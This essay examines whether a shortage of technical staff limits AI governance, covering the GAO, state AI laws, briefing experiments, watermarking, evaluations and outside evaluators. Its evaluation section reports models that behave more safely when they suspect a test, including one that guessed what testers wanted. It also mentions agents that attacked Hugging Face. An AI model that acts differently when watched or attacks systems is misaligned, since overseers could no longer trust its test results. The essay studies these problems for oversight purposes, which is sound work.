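The team's 175 scientists are not all AI specialists. Their fields include microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering, and the laboratory that provides hands-on AI expertise has 15 people. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 finished or continuing assessments since 2019. Eight have AI in the title; five of these are about a particular use, such as drug development, and three are about generative AI. Other recent work includes testimony on using AI against fraud (GAO, *Fraud and Improper Payments*, 2026) and a framework, reported by ExecutiveGov, for comparing American AI capabilities with other countries'. This work is useful to Congress, but little of it would help a member judge a frontier developer's safety claims.

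The team's future is also uncertain. GAO as a whole expects to have 3,210 full-time staff in 2027, about 10% fewer than in late 2024. It has lost almost 200 people since last year's funding disputes, when it avoided a proposed 40% cut, according to FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures*. Neither Brown nor FedScoop says how many people the science team now has.

No law requires GAO to keep the team. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from a congressional commission on biotechnology, would make the team permanent and provide $13.4 million a year for ten years. At GAO's average cost of about $284,000 per employee, that would pay for 47 people, so the money would have to supplement the team's existing budget. The draft still needed sponsors in July.

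Others want OTA back. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million to restart it, Capitol Hill Citizen (2025) reported. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that authorizes OTA, but to reopen the office it would have to provide money and re-establish the governing board and the council of outside advisers. The law forbids OTA to run laboratories or test facilities. A team that tested AI models might break this rule, so Congress would probably have to amend it if it wanted its own evaluators.

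European parliaments set up similar offices in the 1980s and kept them. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology mainly writes short briefings that suit a member with ten minutes before a debate. Doctoral students on placement write many of them. The European Parliament's equivalent, a panel of its members known as STOA, commissions longer studies from outside researchers, so it has some of the same delays that OTA had. Both are much smaller than OTA was, and neither tests AI models.

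### The states, and who wrote California's law

State legislators, many of whom had far less help than a member of Congress, introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024. Texas, which passed a broad AI law in 2025, normally holds one 140-day session every two years. Mistakes are easy to make in these conditions. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes how West Virginia's legislators passed the wrong version of a bill and gave teachers a bigger raise than they had intended. In 1971 the Texas House unanimously commended the Boston Strangler for his work in "population control", which a member had proposed to show that his colleagues did not read what they voted for.

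California's legislature is full-time and well staffed, but it relied heavily on outsiders for its frontier AI law, SB 53. After vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom asked three academics and policy experts for a report. Scholars from Stanford, Berkeley and other institutions wrote the resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) independently of the state. Senator Scott Wiener then revised SB 53 to reflect the report. Three advocacy groups, Encode, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill, which in California usually means helping to write it.

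SB 53 adopts much of the report's advice by requiring companies to publish safety information, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but it departs from the advice on thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues thought training computation worked best as a first filter and warned against relying on ordinary measures of company size, since a small firm can build a powerful model. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. A small company with a dangerous model would therefore escape some of the rules. Legislators may have intended this to protect start-ups, which the report accepts as a legitimate reason for such an exemption.

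New York had more expertise inside the legislature. Alex Bores, who sponsored its RAISE Act in the Assembly, has a master's degree in computer science and had worked as an engineer. But New York later amended the act to bring it closer to California's law. A state without a technically trained legislator can also copy California's law and benefit from California's experts without hiring any, though it would also copy any mistakes they made.

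A state that copies a law still needs people who can apply it. More than 60 individuals and organisations commented on a draft of the California report, and several questioned the state's technical expertise and its ability to regulate AI. Some warned that weak capacity could make safeguards ineffective or harmful, and a few doubted that meaningful oversight was possible. Bommasani and colleagues neither name nor count these critics. At least a quarter of all the comments came from industry, which has a reason to argue that a state is unfit to regulate it. Other commenters suggested ways to build the state's expertise.

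The newest AI laws will increase the need for technical advice. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to state officials, who have to understand the reports. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Illinois will soon make developers hire independent auditors, and California will designate and oversee organisations that verify AI risks. California officials will have to judge whether these organisations are competent. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer a single federal expert agency.

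### Do briefings change what legislators do?

The best evidence comes from an experiment in a part-time state legislature with few staff. Adam Zelizer, a political scientist, worked with an aide to the legislature's veterans caucus, who offered private briefings to 76 members. Each member heard about four bills, chosen at random from 16 meant to help veterans. The briefings covered the problem each bill addressed, its cost and the changes it would make to the law.

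Members cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which they were due a briefing and 8.1% of the others. After adjusting for differences between bills and between members, the gain was 5.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points. That is roughly one extra cosponsor for every five meetings, a good use of an aide's time.

The aide's advice could also reduce support for a bill. One bill contained a serious drafting error, and members who had heard about the error were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill. This is only one case, and Zelizer singled it out afterwards, but catching errors would be the job of a technical adviser on AI. A member who learns that a threshold would miss most of the models it was meant to cover can ask for an amendment before the vote.

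The information also spread. Members who shared an office with someone who had been briefed responded almost 80% as strongly as those who heard the briefing themselves, so a legislature may not need an expert for every member.

Private briefings mostly persuaded members who were already inclined to agree with a bill's sponsor. In a separate experiment, Zelizer had a bipartisan caucus of new members discuss randomly chosen bills, and support rose most among members from the opposite party to the sponsor. Since the parties disagree about AI regulation, joint discussions might be a better use of scarce experts' time than one-to-one meetings.

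Zelizer also found a small-scale parallel to the closure of OTA. The same legislature had once abolished its joint committee on veterans' affairs in a wider reorganisation. The typical House member cosponsored 12.5% of veterans bills in the session before and 4.7% in the session after. Other things may have changed at the same time, but support for other kinds of bill did not fall in the same way.

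These results may not carry over to AI. Few people campaign against veterans, and none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented them, so the aide had little competition. A member who hears about an AI bill from a neutral expert may hear the opposite from several companies. Cosponsoring is also a smaller commitment than voting for a bill that a major employer opposes.

### Lobbyists as a source of expertise

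Lobbyists seem the obvious substitute for technical staff, since they know the subject and cost the legislature nothing. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, tested whether information from lobbyists works as well as information from staff. They returned to the same legislature a year later and had both the caucus aide and an outside advocate give members the same briefings. In a northern state, they had lobbyists for colleges send research to about 200 legislators at a time and ask for supportive tweets.

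| Who provided the information | Change in support (percentage points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Caucus aide, Zelizer's first experiment | +5.0 | 1.6 to 8.4 |
| Caucus aide, a year later | +4.0 | −2.1 to 10.1 |
| Veterans' advocate, same year | −1.2 | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | −1.4 | −4.1 to 1.3 |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | −0.9 | −4.2 to 2.4 |
| College trade association, 2018 | 0.0 | Nobody tweeted |

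Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a neutral aide more than a lobbyist. Their results fit this conclusion but are not strong enough to establish it. The aide's second result and the gap between the aide and the lobbyist could both be due to chance. The tweets are a poor test because almost no one tweeted, with or without the research. Camp and colleagues also cite an experiment in which lobbying changed legislators' positions, but only when the lobbyist took the legislators' staff to dinner.

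These lobbyists were all promoting bills that were already written. Camp and colleagues acknowledge that lobbyists may have more influence earlier, while the text can still change. In August 2024, for example, Wiener accepted several amendments that Anthropic had proposed to California's SB 1047, which was later vetoed. The revised bill limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and it dropped a planned state division for frontier models that would have given California some technical staff of its own.

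A company's suggestion may still be right, and Wiener had reasons to compromise unrelated to expertise, since he needed votes and a governor's signature. Advocacy groups also supply text, as they did for SB 53. Counting the sentences that a bill takes from outsiders would therefore show who had access to its author, but not whether the legislature could judge what it accepted. To judge an amendment, members need someone who can explain what it would change and who does not work for the people proposing it.

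## Is staffing what limits AI governance most?

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it set strict standards based on model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). A good technical adviser might have helped meet that objection. But technical staff can't sign a bill into law, give a regulator legal powers, or consent on a company's behalf to open up its model.

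The binding constraint on AI governance is the input that would improve results most if it alone increased. Whether that input is staff depends on how scarce they are and how far anything else can replace them.

### Two simple models

Suppose an office needs staff, tests that work, legal authority, access to AI models and political will. The measure of each input is the number of AI models the office could oversee in a year if it lacked nothing else. This office has enough staff, tests and political will for 8 models, enough authority for 16 and enough access for 4.

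If overseeing a model always takes all five inputs in fixed proportions, the scarcest one sets the total:

Q = min(S, T, L, A, W) = min(8, 8, 16, 4, 8) = 4

Doubling the staff then changes nothing, because the new engineers have no models to test. If the inputs can partly replace each other, a simple formula for the total is their geometric mean:

Q = (S × T × L × A × W)^(1/5) = (8 × 8 × 16 × 4 × 8)^(1/5) = 8

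| Change | Fixed proportions | Substitution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 |
| Twice the staff | 4 | 9.2 |
| Four times the staff | 4 | 10.6 |
| Twice the access | 8 | 9.2 |

The two formulas use different scales, so only the changes within each column are meaningful. If the inputs can substitute for one another, doubling any of them raises the total by 15%, so the office should start with whichever is easiest to double. That may well be staff, because a ministry can usually hire people faster than a parliament can pass a law.

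Real oversight lies somewhere between the two. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model without any legal power to demand it, so a company's cooperation can replace legal authority for as long as the company keeps cooperating. But testing an unreleased model is impossible without access to it. The inputs also affect each other, since a good researcher may invent a missing test or persuade a developer to share more. A government that seems to be limited by gaps in the science may therefore lack the researchers to fill them.

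### The case for more staff

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the EU has enough people to use the extensive powers it has given its regulators. The AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice wanted it to have 100, and wanted 200 to implement the AI Act as a whole.

Gardhouse and colleagues also compare the AI Office with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR employs 30 people to study almost only the risks from AI agents, and pays research engineers between $200,000 and $340,000. The AI Office has to cover those risks and many others. But METR invents methods that a regulator could borrow, so its headcount is a poor guide to how many people a regulator needs, and an even poorer guide to what one more hire would achieve.

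*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), which is mainly about protecting children and older people from harmful AI products, makes the related argument that automated simulation, expert red-teaming and monitoring after release already exist in prototype, but institutions lack the capacity to use them. This is plausible for a chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice, since a tester can pose as a teenager and read the answers, but much less plausible for a model that may behave differently when it detects signs of a test.

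### What the available methods can do

The best-known evidence that a lack of technical methods limits AI governance most comes from a 2024 position paper by Reuel and colleagues. They sorted policy demands into data, computing power, models and outputs, and in each area found rules that relied on techniques nobody had perfected. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, for instance, promised people a say in how others use their data, but outsiders had few ways of finding out what data a model had been trained on. Chinese rules required recommendation services to stop negative information from spreading, although users could get around the available safeguards. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) likewise found that the tools needed to carry out policy proposals were often missing.

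Hiring more people to apply a method does not help if the method does not exist. But some of these problems have changed a lot in two years.

Watermarking has progressed furthest. In 2024 Reuel and colleagues found significant progress in marking AI-generated content, but detecting unmarked content was still difficult for every medium. Labels became compulsory in the EU on 2 August 2026, according to *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU* (Euronews, 2026). Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, and those with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* that Anthropic has signed the code covering this duty and marks all of Claude's output worldwide. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that some critics claimed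 the marks would make AI writing worse, but experts rejected that claim.

One common way of marking a language model's text uses a secret key to divide the possible next words into "green" and "red" groups at each step, and makes the model slightly favour the green ones. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the green words. About half the words in ordinary text should be green, so the odds of finding at least 130 green words out of 200 by chance are less than one in 50,000. The mark is harder to detect in short text, since at least 13 words out of 20, the same proportion, would be green by chance about one time in eight. Rewording the text also weakens the mark.

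An inspector could check in a few days whether a large provider marks its output, by generating samples and running the detector. This part of the job now mainly requires staff and legal authority. But hiring more inspectors would not make it possible to reliably recognise text from a model that leaves no mark. Most people also can't use the detectors, as Brittney Ball complains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (2026).

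Evaluation has improved in that many more tests exist than in 2024, including the simulated corporate network that AISI and its American counterpart used to test Kimi K3, but the results have become harder to interpret. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) separates three questions: whether a test measures the property it is meant to, whether the test setting resembles real use, and what conclusions the results can support. All three are harder to answer when a model recognises that it is being tested.

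The best evidence that this matters comes from experiments by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, described in *The Evaluation Differential*. A model's covert misbehaviour increased when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, including whether it was in a test, and decreased when they inserted reasoning about being in a test. A good score may therefore partly reflect the model's belief that it is being tested.

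*SayDo* (2026), a November study of models that control robots, is more ambiguous. It gave models hazardous tasks in a single-answer format and a multi-step format, in which the model acts, sees the result through a camera and acts again. Among episodes with visible reasoning, models seemed to suspect a test in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of multi-step ones. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it seemed suspicious and 39% of the others.

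If that model suspected a test in a third of its episodes, its measured rate of unsafe behaviour would be 34%, while the rate in real use might be 39%. But an obviously dangerous task could make a model both more suspicious and more careful, so suspicion may not be the cause of the lower rate. *SayDo* found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes overall. In one episode, the model guessed that it was in a test, decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it. Claude Fable 5.2 gave no sign of suspicion, but the researchers could read only summaries of its reasoning.

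Hiring more people to run existing tests would not fix the shortage of valid ones, but hiring people who can design better tests might, although nobody can promise a solution by a given date. The shortage of valid tests is therefore consistent with a shortage of researchers, but it has little to do with how many officials can read a safety report.

There has been less visible progress on detecting large training runs from outside. Reuel and colleagues mentioned a possible solution, chips that would report or limit their own computations, but a regulator can still check only the runs it knows about.

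In their position paper, Reuel and colleagues call both for researchers to build the missing tools and for governments to acquire staff who understand them. People who cite the paper as evidence that science matters more than staff leave out the second half. Reuel and colleagues argue that officials who don't know how AI development works will struggle to detect violations, and that companies comply better when they face a credible threat of detection. Even an excellent test doesn't create that threat if nobody in the office can run it.

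### Money, authority and political will

IFP and Axel Voss see a lack of money and posts as the main limit. The strongest evidence for their view is the number of jobs that governments never created. Germany, for example, cut two-thirds of the posts planned for its network regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* gives an American example, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on advanced AI chips. The controls often had support from both parties, but in early 2025 the bureau lacked the money to enforce them properly and relied on outdated computer systems. Dean Ball, who wrote the paper, concludes that Congress might underfund even a well-designed AI regulator that had support from both parties and could hire quickly.

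A lack of money is hard to distinguish from a lack of political will in cases like this. A legislature that praises an agency every year but never pays for it may not want the agency's work as much as it claims. A small transfer within the budget can fix the problem if the legislature overlooked the funding, but if it refused deliberately, legislators have to change their minds.

Ramzanali and Lenhart put more weight on authority. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Officials lifted both restrictions within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law.

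The June episode shows that a government can act without a large technical staff or a dedicated AI law. A determined administration had neither when it restricted two of the world's leading developers. But it could lift the restrictions as quickly as it had imposed them, and the companies had no published standard to meet. Technical staff could have helped write one, but only if the administration had wanted to limit its own discretion.

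Authority also determines what outsiders learn after something goes wrong. OpenAI let independent researchers investigate how its agents attacked Hugging Face, and the researchers published a long report. As Platformer points out, no American rule required the company to disclose that much. Another company could have refused, even if the Commerce Department had fifty more engineers.

### When one input is missing

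The American testing centre had skilled staff when officials told it to pause public reports on models. Hiring more testers would have added little to what the public learned, as the fixed-proportions model predicts. It could still have added to what the government knew, because the order restricted publication but not testing. Staffing can therefore limit one of an office's outputs while something else limits another.

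The EU AI Office has had the opposite combination since August 2026, with strong legal powers and few staff. It still sent its first formal requests within three weeks, which fits the substitution model better. A small team with real powers can pick a few important cases and make companies assemble much of the evidence. The Office was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic in December, though legal caution could explain that just as well as a shortage of staff to read them. More staff would probably help the Office quickly, since it already has the powers, cases and documents.

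Regulators can have staff and powers but no agreed way to judge a product, as happened with the AI Act's high-risk rules. Companies and inspectors need technical standards that translate the law into things they can check. These standards were late, which Gardhouse and colleagues identify as a key reason the EU postponed the rules. Spain had already set up its agency and begun to recruit, but hiring more inspectors would not have let it enforce the rules any sooner.

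Publishing the standards won't settle everything either. For accuracy, they set out measures and methods but no threshold that a product must meet. Even deciding which products count as high-risk is difficult. In an expert study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40% had no clear classification. An experienced inspector can make a sensible judgement in such cases, but two inspectors may disagree, and a company can challenge either decision in court.

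Staffing may have contributed to the delay at an earlier stage, because people from industry dominate the committee that writes the standards. Academics and civil society groups can join, but they often lack the time and money. More public experts on the committee might have made the standards better and less dependent on industry. It is doubtful that they would have sped up the work, since more members can also mean more disagreement.

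These cases support the staffing argument most strongly in Brussels, where the other inputs are mostly in place for frontier models. The argument is weaker in Washington, where companies can refuse access and officials can restrict publication. Hiring has not yet enabled any government to solve the problem of models that recognise when they are being tested.

### Contracted evaluators

If staff are scarce mainly because government pay is low, a government could pay an outside organisation that can offer higher salaries. California is preparing for this. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to certify independent organisations that can test frontier models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). A companion law creates a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from carrying out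 the audits it covers. OpenAI supported both laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, feared that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

The Hugging Face investigation is the best example so far of what outside evaluators can do and what they depend on. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay for two, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and reported that it was incomplete. They eventually received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files.

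METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or its plans for preventing another attack. METR stood by its conclusions, but acknowledged that it relies on good relations with AI companies and that its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators in future affected some decisions about wording and redactions.

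None of this suggests that METR got the facts wrong, and its report is much more informative than no report would have been. But the company under investigation controlled the access, scope and computing budget, and a public client could change each of those. The $400,000 is 4% of what Congress gives the American testing centre in a year, so a government could afford a few such investigations. The EU can also compel a company to hand over missing material, whereas METR could only hope to be invited back.

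*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's SB 53 is right to let companies design their own safety practices, because they hold much of the expertise, and to have public bodies verify their claims. It adds that the state will need a stronger network of evaluators. The supply of qualified people is small enough that employers notice each other's hiring. Of the report's 13 writers, one has since joined Anthropic and another California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

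### Competing private regulators

Ball's proposal goes further and would give most of the regulator's work to private bodies. A government commission would license several of them after checking their technical competence and independence. Each would write its own standards and audit the developers that chose to join, normally once a year. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when someone misused their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

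Ball's main practical arguments for private governance are that governments adopt new technology slowly and often underfund their agencies, and that companies would share sensitive information more readily with a neutral private body. He also argues that competition would show which methods work. He does not base his case on hiring. He notes that pay scales and slow recruitment can hurt governments, but in April 2025 he thought the British and American institutes had staffed themselves well.

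Developers might choose the most lenient private regulator. Ball proposes deterring this with a shared penalty. If a poorly supervised model from one company caused serious harm, the commission could revoke the regulator's licence, and every company under that regulator would lose its legal protection. Companies would then have a reason to avoid a regulator known to be careless.

This might work, but the commission would need people who could read the audit and the test transcripts well enough to tell a careless audit from a competent one that missed something hard to find. The commission might also hesitate to use a penalty that would affect several major companies at once, including some that had done nothing wrong, and weak technical evidence would make that hesitation easier to defend.

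The private bodies would have to recruit from AI companies too. Ball suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, or capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. These are much the same safeguards that a public regulator would use, with much the same cost in lost candidates. (Ball himself has since gone to work for OpenAI, according to *Trust but Verify*.)

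Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a single industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and answers to a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. A version for AI could reduce the number of engineers on the public payroll, but it would still need a statute and a public agency with officials able to supervise it.

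### AI tools for regulators

AI could let a small public team do the work of a larger one. Ball expects AI to write evaluations and monitor companies automatically. METR has already shown some of the benefit by delegating much of its analysis of 1,300 extremely long transcripts to AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable". Even if each transcript took only an hour to read, one person would need more than 32 working weeks to read them all once.

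Suppose that 50 of the 1,300 transcripts contain something important, and an AI tool finds 45 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags about 108 transcripts in total, so reading only those reduces the reading by more than 90%. But five important transcripts remain among the 1,192 that nobody has read, and a random check of 100 of those would miss all five nearly two times in three.

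Someone therefore has to measure how often the tool fails before relying on it, for example by planting transcripts with known problems and counting how many it finds. That person also has to decide what counts as important. The choice of tool also matters. Stan notes that the METR investigation used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack, so the two could have shared some blind spots.

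Governments have been slow to use AI for oversight. According to an essay by ChatGPT-6, published in Hetzscholdt's *AI offers powerful capabilities for global regulatory intelligence* (2026), OECD figures show that 35 of 36 countries use AI somewhere in government, but only 12 use it for oversight and accountability. Anyone relying on these numbers should first check them against the OECD's own, and people still have to do this kind of checking when they use AI tools.

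### Who checks the substitutes?

Outside evaluators, private regulators and AI tools could each replace many public employees, especially those who build and run tests, but they are much worse substitutes for the people who specify the work and judge the result. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) warned that an institution unable to verify technical claims can hand significant influence over its decisions to others. It concluded only that some in-house technical capacity is useful, and the argument for an intelligent customer supports much the same conclusion.

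In an investigation like METR's, a few public officials could set the dates and questions, pay for the computing, ask why transcripts were missing, and decide whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid an embarrassing fact. They would not have to read every transcript, but they would need to know enough to tell the evaluators when to go back, and have the authority to make the company give the evaluators access.
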